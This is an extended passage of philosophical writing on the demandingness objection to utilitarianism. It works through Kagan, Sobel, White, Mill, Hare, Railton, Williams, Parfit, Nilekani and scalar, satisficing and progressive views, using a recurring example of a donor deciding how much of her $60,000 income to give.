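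Some philosophers would discount the intuition however many people had it. Braddock (2013), in *Defusing the demandingness objection*, argues that its causes are unreliable, and Tedesco (2011), in *Intuitions and the demands of consequentialism*, would give moral intuitions only a modest role because he takes the evidence to show that they are basically emotional responses. Self-interest is an obvious possible cause, since the people who find large donations unreasonable are often the ones who would have to make them. MacAskill and colleagues add that people readily accept enormous sacrifices in wartime, even of their lives, although the stakes of extreme poverty are just as high. These are reasons for caution, but a utilitarian can't discard intuitions wholesale. Many people accept duties to distant strangers in the first place because of their intuition that they should pull a drowning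 child out of a pond.

### Kagan and the price of ordinary morality

Shelly Kagan, whose *The Limits of Morality* (1989) is the best-known defence of extreme demands, attacks the idea that the sacrifice involved can excuse people from helping. Suppose the donor would inherit $35,000 a year if a rich uncle she dislikes were dead. Ordinary morality forbids her to kill him. This prohibition costs her $35,000 a year, yet no decent person complains that it is too demanding. If she may keep $35,000 a year when strangers need it, the size of the cost can't be the whole reason.

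Kagan used the same point against Scheffler, who proposed letting people multiply the weight of their own interests when they decide what to do. If the donor may count her interests fifty times, her weighted loss from giving the first $1,000 is 0.84, which is more than the recipient's gain of 0.693, so she may keep the money. But the same multiplier would let her steal $1,000 from someone living on $2,000, since her weighted gain of 0.83 is more than the victim's loss of 0.693. To rule out the theft, Scheffler needs a separate reason why harming people is worse than failing to help them.

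A moderate might reply that the uncle has a right not to be killed, while strangers have no comparable right to the donor's salary. This position is reasonable, but it has to be defended as a claim about rights, and it does not refute Kagan's point about cost.

Other theories can be demanding even when nobody is asked for money. Tanyi mentions Kantian prohibitions on lying, which bind even when a lie would save lives, and virtue ethics, which tells people to act as an ideally virtuous person would. But utilitarianism's demands arise more easily. Douglas Portmore points out that it requires you to give up your life, or the lives of people you love, even when the net gain is a single unit of well-being. The donor faces a milder version near the bottom of her table. With $2,100 left and no job to protect, she would have to give away $1,000, almost half of what she lives on, although a recipient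 would gain only 7% more than she lost. A critic can accept that every serious morality is sometimes demanding and still find this requirement absurd.

### Joe's kidney and Sally's life

Sally will die unless she gets a kidney from Joe, who has two healthy ones and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Many people think Joe may refuse. Sobel, in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, uses the case to argue that the size of a sacrifice can't be what is fundamentally wrong with consequentialism:

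1. The critic says that morality can't require Joe to give up the kidney, because it would cost him too much.
2. If Joe keeps it, Sally dies, which costs her more than the operation would have cost him.
3. So if only the size of the cost matters, a theory that lets Joe refuse is more demanding than one that makes him give.
4. To avoid this result, the critic must count costs that a theory *requires* people to bear more heavily than costs it *permits* them to suffer.
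5. Consequentialists deny that there is any such difference, so the critic has already rejected consequentialism before she complains about its demands.

Sobel argues that anyone who believes in the difference should defend it directly, and that the demandingness objection adds nothing fundamental. He doesn't claim that the difference is unreal.

The critic might reply that she is worried about constant demands, and that morality should perhaps at least give people regular breaks. But poverty is constant too, so the people who go without help have the same complaint. Or she might say that a theory shouldn't be faulted for what it merely permits. Sobel answers with a theory that matches ordinary morality except that anyone may do whatever they like to Joe. It requires nothing unusual of him, but he could surely object to the harm it allows others to do to him.

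She could also refuse to add up costs across people and look only at who loses most. Sally then has the stronger complaint, but the donor eventually has a strong one too. Once the donor has given away $30,000, she has lost as much as any one recipient gains, and at $35,000 she has lost more (0.875 against 0.693). Someone who rejects adding could tell her to stop there. This works only for gifts of cash. If the gifts save lives, each person the donor fails to help loses far more than she does. Sobel would also say that refusing to add is itself a break with consequentialism, and that the dispute over adding is much older than the one about demands.

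The best reply to Sobel accepts his distinction between requiring and permitting but denies that it makes the size of a burden irrelevant. Joe must call an ambulance for Sally if she collapses in front of him, but on the common view he need not give her a kidney. Both are cases of helping, so the distinction applies equally to each, and only the burden on Joe differs. The surveys fit this reply, since people saw less reason to make a sacrifice as it grew larger. *Dimensions of Demandingness* defends a related view, on which several distinct dimensions of the objection explain why some burdens count and others don't. Sobel would still be right to say that the break with consequentialism came earlier, but anyone who has made that break needs to know how much morality may require, and that depends partly on the size of the sacrifice.

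The mismatch form of the objection also remains viable. A person can be confident that Joe may keep his kidney without knowing why, and Sobel accepts that such intuitions about demands might point to a real problem. But the argument is then only as strong as the intuition, and the surveys show that many people don't share it.

### Answering for other people's misery

White agrees that the burden of complying with utilitarianism is the wrong thing to object to, and adds a dilemma. If morality sets a fixed limit on what anyone must give, say $6,000 a year for the donor, then once she reaches it, her duty is the same whether her next gift would buy somebody a blanket or stop a famine, which seems wrong. If the limit instead rises with other people's need, the critic must say that present needs aren't great enough to require more of her, and that a pair of new shoes for the donor outweighs medicine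 somebody needs to live, which hardly anyone believes when it is put so plainly.

Brian McElwee defends the focus on cost by arguing that costs people must impose on themselves are special because they require willpower. Joe has to walk into the hospital, whereas Sally would die without doing anything. White replies that motivation often follows moral belief, so people may be unwilling to give mainly because they don't think they have to. What people find easy also depends on their upbringing and their society, which should be open to moral criticism. And obeying an evil order isn't permissible just because disobeying it would be very hard.

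White's own explanation is that utilitarianism makes people answerable for too much. If a swimmer drowns because nobody was watching, the lifeguard has to explain himself because he had a duty to watch. The other people on the beach do not, even though any of them could have saved her. Under utilitarianism, the donor has a similar duty to everyone she could help, so she has to justify each purchase against everything else she could have done with the money.

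White thinks this is a burden even if the utilitarian donor never gives up a penny. Part of the burden is the pressure of needing such a strong justification for ordinary choices, and the other part is what White calls the "ownership of misery". A doctor who gives the last intensive-care bed to the patient who needs it most has done nothing wrong, but if the other patient gets worse, she will feel that it was partly her doing. The donor is in the same position with respect to a vast number of strangers.

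This explains several things that the cost reading can't. Refraining from murder may require a large sacrifice, but it makes you answerable only for harm you do yourself, so nobody calls it too demanding. The burden also falls on rich and poor alike, since even a person who gains from other people's donations has to answer for everyone she might have helped. It also explains why Scheffler's multiplier wouldn't satisfy the critic. The donor could keep her $60,000, but she would still have to offer her own comfort as the reason other people are worse off.

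White claims only to have explained the objection, not to have shown that it succeeds. The explanation fits some cases better than others. Joe is answerable to Sally, who is in front of him asking for help, and almost any moral theory would expect him to give her a reason for refusing. People who think he may refuse seem to be worried about the loss of his kidney. White's account works best for the donor's dinners, where each sacrifice is small but constantly having to justify the dinners is a considerable burden. If she set up a standing order for her donations and stopped thinking about it, she would escape much of that burden, but she would still have to justify whatever money she kept.

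## A standard that need not guide deliberation

A donor with a standing order gives every month without calculating, but whether her gift is right still depends on how much good it does. Keeping the utilitarian criterion while deciding by other means is the oldest way of using utilitarianism as a framework, and Mill used it in 1861 to answer people who thought the theory was too demanding.

### Mill's reply and its exception

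In *Utilitarianism*, Mill considers the complaint that it is "exacting too much" to require people always to act from a wish to promote the general interests of society. He answers that the critics have confused the rule of action with the motive for it. A man who saves someone from drowning does right whether he acts from duty or hopes to be paid. Mill thinks that ninety-nine hundredths of our actions are done from motives other than duty, "and rightly so done, if the rule of duty does not condemn them".

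The rescue plainly doesn't violate the rule of duty, but the donor's dinner may well. Mill has no objection to friendship as her motive for buying it, but the purchase fails the test if the hundred dollars would do more good elsewhere. Mill has another argument that would help her more. He says that only one person in a thousand is ever in a position to be a public benefactor, and that everyone else need only attend to the few people their actions affect. But this is a claim about what people could achieve in 1861, and someone who can now save a life for a few thousand dollars is in a position to be a public benefactor.

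A motive is also different from a decision procedure, since a person may be moved by love and still have to work out what to do. Mill discusses procedure when he compares moral rules to the almanac that sailors take to sea, in which the astronomical calculations are already done. The comparison is a good one, but it does not make utilitarianism less demanding for the donor. An almanac is useful because it gives the same answer as the calculation would. Similarly, a moral rule is useful because it matches what the utilitarian calculation would require, and adopting a more lenient rule would not reduce that requirement.

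The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004) gives an example that separates principle from method much more sharply. Suppose God wills the greatest happiness and has arranged the world so that people promote it by sensibly pursuing their own interests. A believer could then leave calculating the general happiness to God and reason as an egoist, although the principle that justified her reasoning would be utilitarian. In that world the donor could keep her $60,000 and do nothing wrong, but only because of how God had arranged things. In a world where her interests conflict with the general happiness, separating the principle from the method doesn't remove the conflict. Sidgwick accepted this, and in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he says that, for a utilitarian, it is always wrong to knowingly do anything other than what you believe will most promote universal happiness.

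### What Bales did and did not defend

Bales explains the modern version of the distinction with a question from Plato. Euthyphro proposes that pious acts are the ones all the gods love, and Socrates asks whether the gods love these acts because they are pious or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. If the first is true, the gods' love might mark out every pious act without making it pious. An account of rightness, in Bales's sense, has to specify the feature that makes right acts right. For an act-utilitarian, that feature is doing at least as much good as any alternative. This account could be true even if nobody had a usable method for finding the acts that fit it.

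This answers several objections, including one about an infinite regress. Suppose a woman must choose between A and B, so she starts to calculate. Calculating is itself a third option, C, so she has to consider whether C is best. Considering that is a fourth option, and so on, so she never acts. If well-being is only the criterion, the regress does not arise, because one of her options is best whether or not she finishes thinking about it.

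Bales does not claim to answer the demandingness objection. He quotes R. B. Brandt's complaint that, for an act-utilitarian, a man who brings home his month's pay should spend it on his family only if it would do no more good elsewhere. Bales uses the complaint to explain why some philosophers preferred rule-utilitarianism, and he warns that he isn't defending act-utilitarianism against every objection. He also discusses Brandt's example of a Frenchman who heats his rooms in wartime. If Brandt is only criticising how the Frenchman reasons, Bales argues, the example doesn't count against the criterion. But he agrees that Brandt has found a serious flaw if the criterion implies that the Frenchman acts rightly. The complaint about the month's pay is also about what the theory counts as right, so distinguishing the criterion from a decision procedure doesn't answer it.

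Cekić (2018), in *Utilitarizam*, nevertheless argues that the separation arose as a reply to demandingness. Whether this is true depends on which demand he means, and he discusses four:

- Utilitarians have to treat every choice as a moral one, even whether to eat an orange or an apple for lunch.
- They have to give up any special concern for their own point of view.
- They have to redefine words such as "right" and "duty", which in ordinary speech don't mean maximising anything.
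- They have to know every consequence of what they do if they are to be sure of avoiding wrong.

According to Cekić's own history, philosophers first used the distinction to answer the complaint that nobody can assess all the consequences of every possible act. David Brink later used it to answer the charge that utilitarians must take an impersonal point of view. Neither use has much to do with how much money the donor must give, so Cekić's claim is true of demands on knowledge but misleading about demands for sacrifice.

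Cekić also thinks that the separation is incoherent. He argues that we identify the best outcome in order to bring it about, so we can't have a utilitarian reason to choose a procedure that keeps us from doing so. He also asks how anyone could know that her procedure works without doing the calculations it is meant to replace. The question about knowledge has a reasonable answer, which is that a donor can check the record of a habit, just as a saver can check every few years how her index fund has done without forecasting the price of any share.

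The charge of incoherence is stronger against people who choose a procedure *because* it is undemanding. According to Cekić, the philosopher Paul Hurley thinks the separation lets people choose a procedure that makes no unreasonable demands on them. But in a passage that Cekić quotes, Bales says that the criterion favours a procedure only to the extent that it reliably identifies the acts that maximise utility. A utilitarian could even decide by throwing dice if that met this condition. She could also follow a comfortable rule of thumb, but its comfort would count in its favour only if it helped her identify those acts.

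### Hare's two levels and Railton's husband

R. M. Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) turns the separation into an account of how people should think. At the intuitive level, a person follows fairly simple learned principles and feels guilty if she breaks them. At the critical level, she reasons as an impartial utilitarian. Hare imagines an "archangel" who has superhuman knowledge and no bias, and so needs only critical thinking. He also imagines a "prole" who is incapable of critical thinking and must always rely on principles. Each of us is partly like both. We need critical thinking when our principles conflict, when a case is so unusual that they may not fit it, and when we are deciding which principles to hold.

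On an ordinary payday, when her principles don't conflict and nothing is unusual, the donor can follow rules such as "look after your family" and "give something to charity" with a clear conscience. But she still has to ask whether these are the right principles to hold. An archangel choosing them for her would allow for her weaknesses, because a principle she could never keep would be useless. But if she could manage to give $20,000 every year, he would choose a more demanding principle than "give something to charity".

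Critics doubt that anyone can keep the two levels apart, because a person who regards her principles as merely useful may not feel bound by them. Hare replied that he did his own moral thinking this way, so it must be possible. Peter Railton's "Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality" (1984) gives a fuller picture of such a person. In his example, Juan and Linda are married but live apart, usually seeing each other every other week. One week Linda seems depressed, so Juan decides to make an extra trip. He could have sent the fare to Oxfam to help dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton grants that this might have done more good, even after counting Linda's unhappiness, Juan's guilt and any harm to the marriage.

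Juan is what Railton calls a sophisticated consequentialist. He travels because he loves Linda, without considering the general good, but he would try to live differently if he came to believe his way of life was morally indefensible. Railton compares this to a tennis player who is so anxious to win that she plays badly. She may win more often if she becomes absorbed in the game, and she can do that while still wanting to win.

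Railton allows that Juan may have acted wrongly in making the trip while having exactly the character he ought to have. If he were the sort of man who could calmly send the fare to Oxfam while Linda was miserable, he would probably be less loving, and over his whole life he might do less good.

### George, Jim and the wife in the water

The separation is a better reply to the objection about integrity, which people sometimes confuse with the objection about demandingness. In his half of Smart and Williams, Bernard Williams tells two stories. In the first, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, is in poor health and can't find work. His wife's job strains the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research, but if he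 refuses, the post will go to someone who will pursue it with more zeal.

Jim, a botanist on an expedition, walks into the square of a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers Jim, as a guest, the privilege of shooting one captive himself. If he accepts, the others will go free, but if he refuses, the soldiers will kill all twenty. The captives are begging him to accept.

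Williams thinks a utilitarian must say that George should take the job and that Jim should shoot, and must regard both answers as obvious. He thinks the answer about George is wrong and the one about Jim is probably right, though not obviously. He objects mainly to how the utilitarian reaches these answers. A consequentialist holds people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, which Williams calls negative responsibility, so what George ought to do depends on a rival chemist's ambitions. Williams finds it absurd to expect a man to step aside from commitments he has built his life around "when the sums come in from the utility network". That demand would alienate him from his own actions, and in that sense it attacks his integrity.

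Williams argues that adding George's distress to the sum won't help the utilitarian. If taking the job is best before anyone counts the distress, then by utilitarian standards George is upset about doing the right thing, and a consistent utilitarian should give such feelings little weight or none. Williams supports this with the case of a harmless minority whom most people can't bear to see. A utilitarian who gave the majority's discomfort full weight might have to recommend removing the minority.

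None of this concerns how much money or comfort George must give up, since the job would leave him better off. Williams says our "apparently boundless obligation" to improve the world raises a real but separate question. Limits on that obligation wouldn't settle Jim's case, because hardly anyone thinks Jim could say the captives were none of his business.

In a later paper, "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), Williams considers a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Some philosophers would justify saving her by saying that it is permissible to save one's wife in situations of this kind. Williams says that if the man himself had to think this before rescuing her, he would have "one thought too many".

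Separating the standard from deliberation answers this objection well. A utilitarian can hope that the husband thinks only of his wife, because people who love each other like that generally have better lives. She can say the same about Juan booking his ticket. But the extra thought may come back when Juan reflects on how he lives. When a friend asks how he reconciles the marriage with his moral views, Juan says that the world is better when people can have a relationship like his and Linda's. Linda might reasonably wonder what he would do if he stopped believing that.

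Juan's wife has little reason to worry, since most decent people would reconsider a relationship that they discovered was doing terrible harm. Juan's condition is stricter, though, because a maximising utilitarian's way of life is open to question whenever he could adopt a better one. George is in a worse position than Juan. He may refuse the job out of conviction, without thinking about utility, but by the utilitarian standard he still ought to have accepted it. Separating the standard from the decision procedure lets George deliberate in his own way, but it doesn't change the verdict that Williams rejects.

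Williams goes further and denies that a direct utilitarian such as Smart can separate justification from motivation. Because Smart would praise or blame people according to the effects of doing so, knowing that an act was wrong doesn't settle whether to blame anyone for it. Williams concludes that the only remaining use for a claim about rightness is to help people decide what to do, and that it is therefore a claim about what they should think about. He overlooks other uses. The donor, for example, might consult the standard once a year when she reviews her standing order and ignore it when she eats at restaurants.

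Still, Williams is right that a standard can be too far removed from how people deliberate. Suppose the world would go best if nobody thought as a utilitarian, and utilitarians asked only that people think in whatever way is best. He doubts that such a view would deserve to be called utilitarianism.

### Whether the donor owes any less

When the complaint is about the size of the sacrifice, the separation runs into a short argument:

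1. The criterion of rightness determines which acts are wrong.
2. Changing how a person decides does not change the criterion.
3. So if it is wrong for the donor to keep the $35,000 when she calculates, it is still wrong when she decides by habit or affection.

A defender could object that a new method may change the effects of giving, even though it doesn't change the criterion. This is true, but making it easier to give tends to make the donor owe more, because she has less excuse for giving less. If a standing order spares her the strain of deciding how much to give, she might stay cheerful on $35,000 a year instead of $40,000, and the most she could sustainably give would rise from $20,000 to $25,000.

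A more promising reply looks at character instead of method. Adams (1976), in *Motive Utilitarianism*, considers applying the test of utility directly to motives, as Bentham did, and argues that the best motives don't always lead to the best acts. In his example, Jack, an art lover visiting Chartres cathedral for the first time, had planned to spend the morning there but stays all day because he wants to see everything. He will miss dinner and have to drive for hours in the dark, which he hates. Late in the day he is looking at carvings he doesn't enjoy very much, and he would be happier on balance if he left. But if he had been the kind of person who leaves at the optimal moment, he would probably have enjoyed the cathedral much less.

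Perhaps the donor is like Jack, and the best character for her would sometimes lead her to spend money on dinners that no calculation could justify. Like the risk of burnout, this may be a reason for her to give $20,000 a year instead of $35,000. But to defend keeping all $60,000, she would have to show that she can't be both warm and generous, and many people are both.

Railton claims only that how much morality disrupts a person's life depends on how bad the state of the world is, what institutions exist, how other people act and how much that person is able to do. If wealth were more fairly distributed and more people accepted their responsibilities, doing good would not have to disrupt anyone's everyday life so much. This may be a good explanation of why utilitarianism is demanding at present, but in giving it Railton concedes that the theory is demanding.

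### Wrong but blameless

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) makes the best case that a person can do wrong without deserving blame. In his example, Clare can either benefit her own child or give a much greater benefit to a stranger. She benefits her child out of love. By a consequentialist standard she acts wrongly, and she knows it. But it would also be wrong for her to make herself lose that love, since the results would be worse overall. Parfit calls this blameless wrongdoing.

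Clare is excused only because it would be wrong for her to get rid of the motive she acts from, and she can't keep that motive while reliably avoiding acts like this one. Juan's extra trip could be excused on the same grounds. The donor's weekly dinner probably couldn't, because she could keep her friends and learn to like cheaper restaurants. Keeping an extra $35,000 every year would be even harder to excuse, unless her whole capacity for affection depended on it.

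A utilitarian can also point out that blaming someone is an act with consequences. If the donor gives $20,000 and her friends scold her for not giving $35,000, she may decide that she can't please them and give less, so they should thank her instead. For this sort of reason, Sidgwick thought it useful to keep praising people who do more than most, even though a utilitarian must think that they ought to do the best they can. Smart even thought that a utilitarian living among people with magical beliefs should praise and blame them by their own standards if trying to impose utilitarian ones would only cause confusion.

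This shows that blaming the donor may be unwise, but not that she is blameless. If criticism always made cruel people crueller, it would be a mistake to criticise them, though they would deserve it as much as they do now. Williams adds that blame works partly because people think it is fair, so blaming people merely for effect would work less well if everyone knew that was its purpose. The donor would also find it hard to blame herself if she thought guilt was only a device for making her give.

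Calling an act "wrong but blameless" only partly answers the demandingness objection. It helps with the case of Harriet Tubman, because a utilitarian can say that she fell short of the best possible act without suggesting that anyone should reproach her. It helps much less with the donor, who is asking what she may do with next month's salary. If keeping it would be wrong, she may not keep it, even if nobody would blame her afterwards.

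The utilitarian could reply that "wrong" just means "less good than something else the donor could have done". That would soften the judgment, but it would also remove the requirement, since people are free to do many things that are less good than an alternative. If "wrong" keeps its usual force, the sacrifice is still compulsory and the objection remains. If it loses that force, the utilitarian has answered the objection by giving up the claim that people must do what is best. That answer changes the criterion, and it would be available even if the donor calculated constantly.

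### Nilekani's second-order theory

*Second order consequentialism* (Nilekani, 2022) applies the consequentialist standard to moral theories instead of directly to acts. A first-order theory tells people what to do when they face a decision, and a second-order theory explains which first-order theory they should adopt. Nilekani's version recommends the moral principles that would lead to the best consequences in the long run if we adopted and internalised them.

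Nilekani argues that demandingness can't be properly addressed without some second-order theory. Every moral theory has to specify how much people must do, and any proposed level is incomplete until somebody justifies it. If a moderate says the donor owes 10% of her income, she can fairly ask why it isn't 5% or 30%. The moderate may say 10% feels right, but people with money have an obvious reason to feel that way, and Nilekani wants a theory we can use to question intuitions we have grounds to suspect.

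This example uses invented numbers to show how such a theory might set the level. A thousand people earn $60,000 each. The more their shared morality requires of them, the fewer will comply, and those who don't comply give nothing.

| Yearly gift required | People who comply | Total given |
|---|---|---|
| $35,000 | 20 | $700,000 |
| $12,000 | 200 | $2.4 million |
| $3,000 | 500 | $1.5 million |

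If the total given is a fair guide to the good done, they should adopt the morality that asks for $12,000. A donor who gives that much has done what she ought to do, and needs no excuse. This answers the argument that her method makes no difference, because it denies that the consequentialist standard applies to her gift. It also differs from the theory Bales defended. Nilekani says that it most resembles Hooker's rule-consequentialism, except that, unlike Hooker, he doesn't insist that the best first-order theory must consist of rules, or that there is only one.

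If the donor is choosing principles only for herself and can sustain gifts of $20,000, then $12,000 is too little. The lower figure follows only if she must choose for everyone, including the 800 people who will ignore it. A maximising utilitarian does not need a second-order theory to justify a level of demand, because maximising already sets one at the point where giving more would do no more good. Nilekani's argument is best directed at people who find that level unacceptable and have no principled alternative.

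Nilekani also proposes that we adopt whatever standards of blameworthiness would have the best consequences. Critics object that this would let us blame people who have clearly done nothing wrong whenever doing so was useful. He replies that he is assessing whole practices of blaming, not single occasions. This reply may also meet part of Williams's worry about openness. For example, drivers know that officials chose the speed limit for its effects, and most still think it fair to fine people who break it.

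For collective problems such as pollution, Nilekani would blame people who fail to join the right kind of group effort, but not people who only contribute imperfectly. If poverty is a similar problem, the donor would be to blame for ignoring it, but not for giving less than $35,000.

### Asking for less than people owe

If people respond best to a modest standard, a utilitarian may have a reason to teach them one that she doesn't believe is correct. Sidgwick faced a version of this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he sent Mill a draft pamphlet about religious conformity in 1867. His Cambridge fellowship then required him to subscribe to the Church of England's articles of faith. Mill urged him to consider the larger question of when the duty of truthfulness has exceptions. Sidgwick gave up the fellowship in 1869, but he apparently concluded that continuing to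 attack organised religion in public would not promote the general happiness.

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick concluded more generally that a utilitarian may sometimes do right by privately recommending what it would be wrong to advocate openly, or by teaching some people what it would be wrong to teach others. He thought that secrecy may even make an act right that would otherwise be wrong, and that this opinion should itself be kept fairly secret. Philosophers call this view esoteric morality.

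Williams called it "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residences of British colonial governors. In his reply to Smart, he had already argued that a utilitarian élite governing a non-utilitarian public would have to manipulate it, and would very probably need coercion or severe political restrictions to stay in power. Some unequal societies have been innocent in that nobody in them realised things could be otherwise. Williams thinks a utilitarian élite could not be innocent in this way, because utilitarians believe in deliberately changing people's attitudes by whatever methods work.

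Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick in "Secrecy in Consequentialism" (2010). They argue that a consequentialist has to accept that it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, since publicity can change an act's consequences. They also think this helps explain how someone can accept consequentialism while disapproving of some of its implications, because disapproving of an act may be useful even when the act is right. Their defence of the logic is convincing, and it doesn't require a ruling class, since any individual might face such a choice. Adopting it as a policy is much riskier, because people who believe they are entitled to a secret exception are often wrong, and secrecy prevents others from correcting them.

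Charitable giving shows that a utilitarian can sometimes ask for less without deceiving anyone. In *The Life You Can Save* (2009), Singer argues for a very demanding standard but proposes that financially comfortable people give roughly 5% of their income, because asking for much more might put them off giving at all. For the donor, that would be $3,000 a year. Singer explains both standards in the same book, so he misleads nobody. But if his argument for the demanding standard convinces her, she will understand that $3,000 is what he thinks it useful to ask of the public, and that he has given her no reason to think it is all she owes.

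## Ranking actions without a duty to do the best

Singer asks the public for less than he thinks people owe. Utilitarians could instead lower the duty itself by dropping the claim that anything short of the best is wrong. Giving $35,000 a year would still be better than giving $20,000, but it would not be the donor's duty merely because it did the most good.

### Mill on duty and punishment

Mill goes part of the way in the last chapter of *Utilitarianism*, where he reserves the word "wrong" for acts that deserve punishment by the law, public opinion or the person's own conscience. This lets him separate immorality from "simple inexpediency". *Bain's Theory of Moral Judgment and the Development of Mill's Utilitarianism* explains that such inexpediency often means only failing to help people who have no acknowledged claim to our assistance. If the donor keeps her money, that may be merely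 inexpedient.

Mill made a similar distinction in his book on Auguste Comte, the French founder of positivism, who wanted people to live for others and starve their personal desires. Mill objects that public opinion shouldn't bind people to do everything they would deserve praise for doing. He thinks everyone has to meet a certain standard of concern for others, and anything beyond it is to their credit. The standard rises as uncommon virtues become common and join the list of obligations, as Mill says in a passage quoted in *Progressive Consequentialism* (Jamieson and Elliot, 2009).

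This gives the donor an odd answer. If people on her income usually give $600 a year, a gift of $3,000 is more than her duty. If the next generation usually gives $3,000, the same gift will be the least that anyone can decently do, although the recipients need it no more than before. Mill might welcome this change as moral progress, but on his view the donor also has less of a duty to give when her neighbours give less.

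It is also unclear what a utilitarian can mean by deserving punishment. In *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, Norcross imagines Agnes, who has always done as much good as she could. Punishing her as a scapegoat would do slightly more good than leaving her alone. If an act is wrong whenever punishing it has the best results, Agnes has done wrong, which is absurd. Defining a wrong act as one we *ought* to punish doesn't help, because "ought" needs explaining as much as "wrong" does. Norcross concludes that utilitarians can't define wrongness in terms of punishment or blame.

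Chappell, in *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, replies that utilitarians can still define wrongness by the blame an act warrants, which doesn't depend on whether blaming is useful. Agnes warrants no blame. Utilitarians can accept this, but they then need a separate account of when blame is warranted, because adding up well-being won't provide one.

### Norcross's scale

Norcross prefers to stop looking for a line between right and wrong. On his view, scalar utilitarianism, one act is better than another to the extent that its consequences are better, and there is stronger moral reason to do the better act. There is no further fact about which acts morality requires. If a doctor hears of an epidemic in a remote village, the best thing he can do may be to go and help, at great risk to himself. Norcross would say neither that the doctor must go nor that he is "completely unstained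 morally" if he stays at home. Nobody can go beyond duty on this view, since it contains no duties. Norcross thinks that when people describe acts as beyond duty, they have in mind acts much better than we would expect of a reasonably decent person.

His main argument concerns how much the line could matter to a utilitarian. Suppose that people must give at least $10,000. Smith is wavering between $9,000 and $10,000, Jones is wavering between $7,999 and $9,000, and you have time to talk to only one of them. If crossing the line has any importance of its own, it should outweigh a single dollar, so you should talk to Smith. But no utilitarian would choose Smith, because Jones would add $1,001 and Smith only $1,000.

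The example shows that the line doesn't matter to the persuader, but it may still matter to Smith, who has to decide what to do. Lawlor (2009), in *The rejection of scalar consequentialism*, similarly objects that the argument shows only that consequentialists don't care about permissibility. Gerald Lang tried to turn the argument against Norcross. A persuader who could get either 20% of Jones's income and nothing from Smith, or 10% from each, would be indifferent between the two. Lang argued that, by Norcross's test, the difference between a better and a worse gift would then be unimportant too. Tobia, in *A Defense of Scalar Utilitarianism*, answers that a fact can be fundamental to a theory without bearing on the decision at hand. This is a good answer to Lang, but it also weakens Norcross's original argument, because Smith's duty might be a fact of this kind too.

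Norcross also argues that any line between right and wrong is arbitrary, even one drawn just below the best option. We give medals to the first three runners in a race only by convention. Keeping a promise differs in kind from breaking it, whereas $9,999 and $10,000 differ by a dollar. Chappell makes a related complaint against maximisers, who have to call an act wrong however little it falls short, and compares this to "getting worked up over a lost penny in Utopia". The complaint is fair, but a theory could meet it by permitting acts that fall slightly short of the best and still require the donor to give $34,000 a year.

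### Good enough, or merely better

Other utilitarians still divide acts into right and wrong but don't require the best act. According to satisficing consequentialism, an act is right if its consequences are good enough, even when better ones were available. Michael Slote brought the idea into ethics in the 1980s, and the word "satisficing" comes from the economist Herbert Simon. According to Jamieson and Elliot's progressive consequentialism, an act is right if it improves the world and no other act that takes the same effort would improve it more.

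The table shows how these views apply to the donor, assuming that only the effects of her donations count and that they go to the best charities. In this example, the satisficing line is 10% of her income, and she can give at most $35,000 without losing her job.

| Yearly gift | Maximising | Satisficing | Progressive | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Worst of the four |
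| $600 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Better than nothing |
| $6,000 | Wrong | Right | Right | Better than $600 |
| $35,000 | Right | Right, and more than her duty | Right, and more than her duty | Best of the four |

Jamieson and Elliot ask why anyone should put the satisficing line at, say, 20% of the best possible result and not at 19.9% or 20.1%. They also think satisficers have mistaken a good way of deciding for a standard of rightness. Simon was describing how people choose when searching for better options takes a lot of time or effort, and it then makes sense to take the first one that is good enough. But the donor already knows that $35,000 would do more good than $6,000, and she wants to know whether she may keep the difference.

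Satisficing can also permit pointless waste. In an example from Tim Mulgan, Achilles is locked in a room with a keypad and a screen showing how many people live below the poverty line. Whatever number he types, that many people will rise above the line and the door will open. He sacrifices nothing by typing a larger number. Yet if he types a smaller one and says that the result is good enough, a simple satisficer has to agree. Ben Bradley describes cases in which the theory even seems to let people prevent a better outcome, as long as the resulting outcome is good enough.

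Chappell (2019), in *Willpower Satisficing*, avoids this by limiting how much effort morality can require, rather than how much good. People must do the best they can within that limit. Achilles then has to type the full number, since it is no harder to type than any other. If the limit for the donor is whatever effort it takes to part with $6,000, she may not send the money to a charity that does a tenth as much good as another.

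Kagan's objection to Scheffler's multiplier, that a permission not to help becomes a permission to harm, also applies to a limit on effort. If the donor may keep $5,000 that would have saved a stranger, it seems she may also kill a stranger for $5,000. Chappell answers with his account of blame. A killer is usually vividly aware of the victim, whereas most of us barely notice the people we could save through charity. Someone who ignores a need right in front of her shows less good will than someone who ignores a distant one, so she deserves more blame. On his account, this is why killing is wrong and failing to donate is not.

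This gives the right result in ordinary cases, but it makes wrongness depend on what people happen to notice. If the donor reads a letter from a clinic about one child, keeping the $5,000 becomes more blameworthy. Chappell could say that leaving such letters unopened also shows a lack of good will. But then so does ignoring distant poverty, which she has known about for years, and the difference in wrongness between killing and not donating shrinks again.

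The progressive view depends on what we compare an act with. Jamieson and Elliot compare it with how things would go if the person acting didn't exist. They reject a comparison with the world just before the act, because when a disaster is making everything worse, a person would have to make an enormous effort just to get things back to where they were. They also reject a comparison with what the person would have done anyway, because it would require far more of Gandhi than of the fraudster Bernard Madoff.

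The donor may pass that test before she gives anything, since her work and her friendships already make the world better. What she owes then depends on the rule about effort, and Jamieson and Elliot leave open what counts as effort. If it means money, her hundred-dollar dinner is wrong, as is nearly everything else she buys for pleasure, because donating the money would do more good. If it means personal sacrifice, the dinner requires none, so she may enjoy it. The rule could therefore require almost everything of her or almost nothing. Jamieson and Elliot accept that any plausible consequentialist morality may be very demanding by common-sense standards, and that the fault may be ours.

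### Whether a ranking can guide anyone

The scalar view avoids these difficulties because it sets no threshold between right and wrong actions, but critics say that it therefore can't guide action. Lawlor uses Mulgan's keypad example to make the point. A maximiser can tell Achilles that he has a conclusive reason to type the full number, while Norcross can say only that it would be best.

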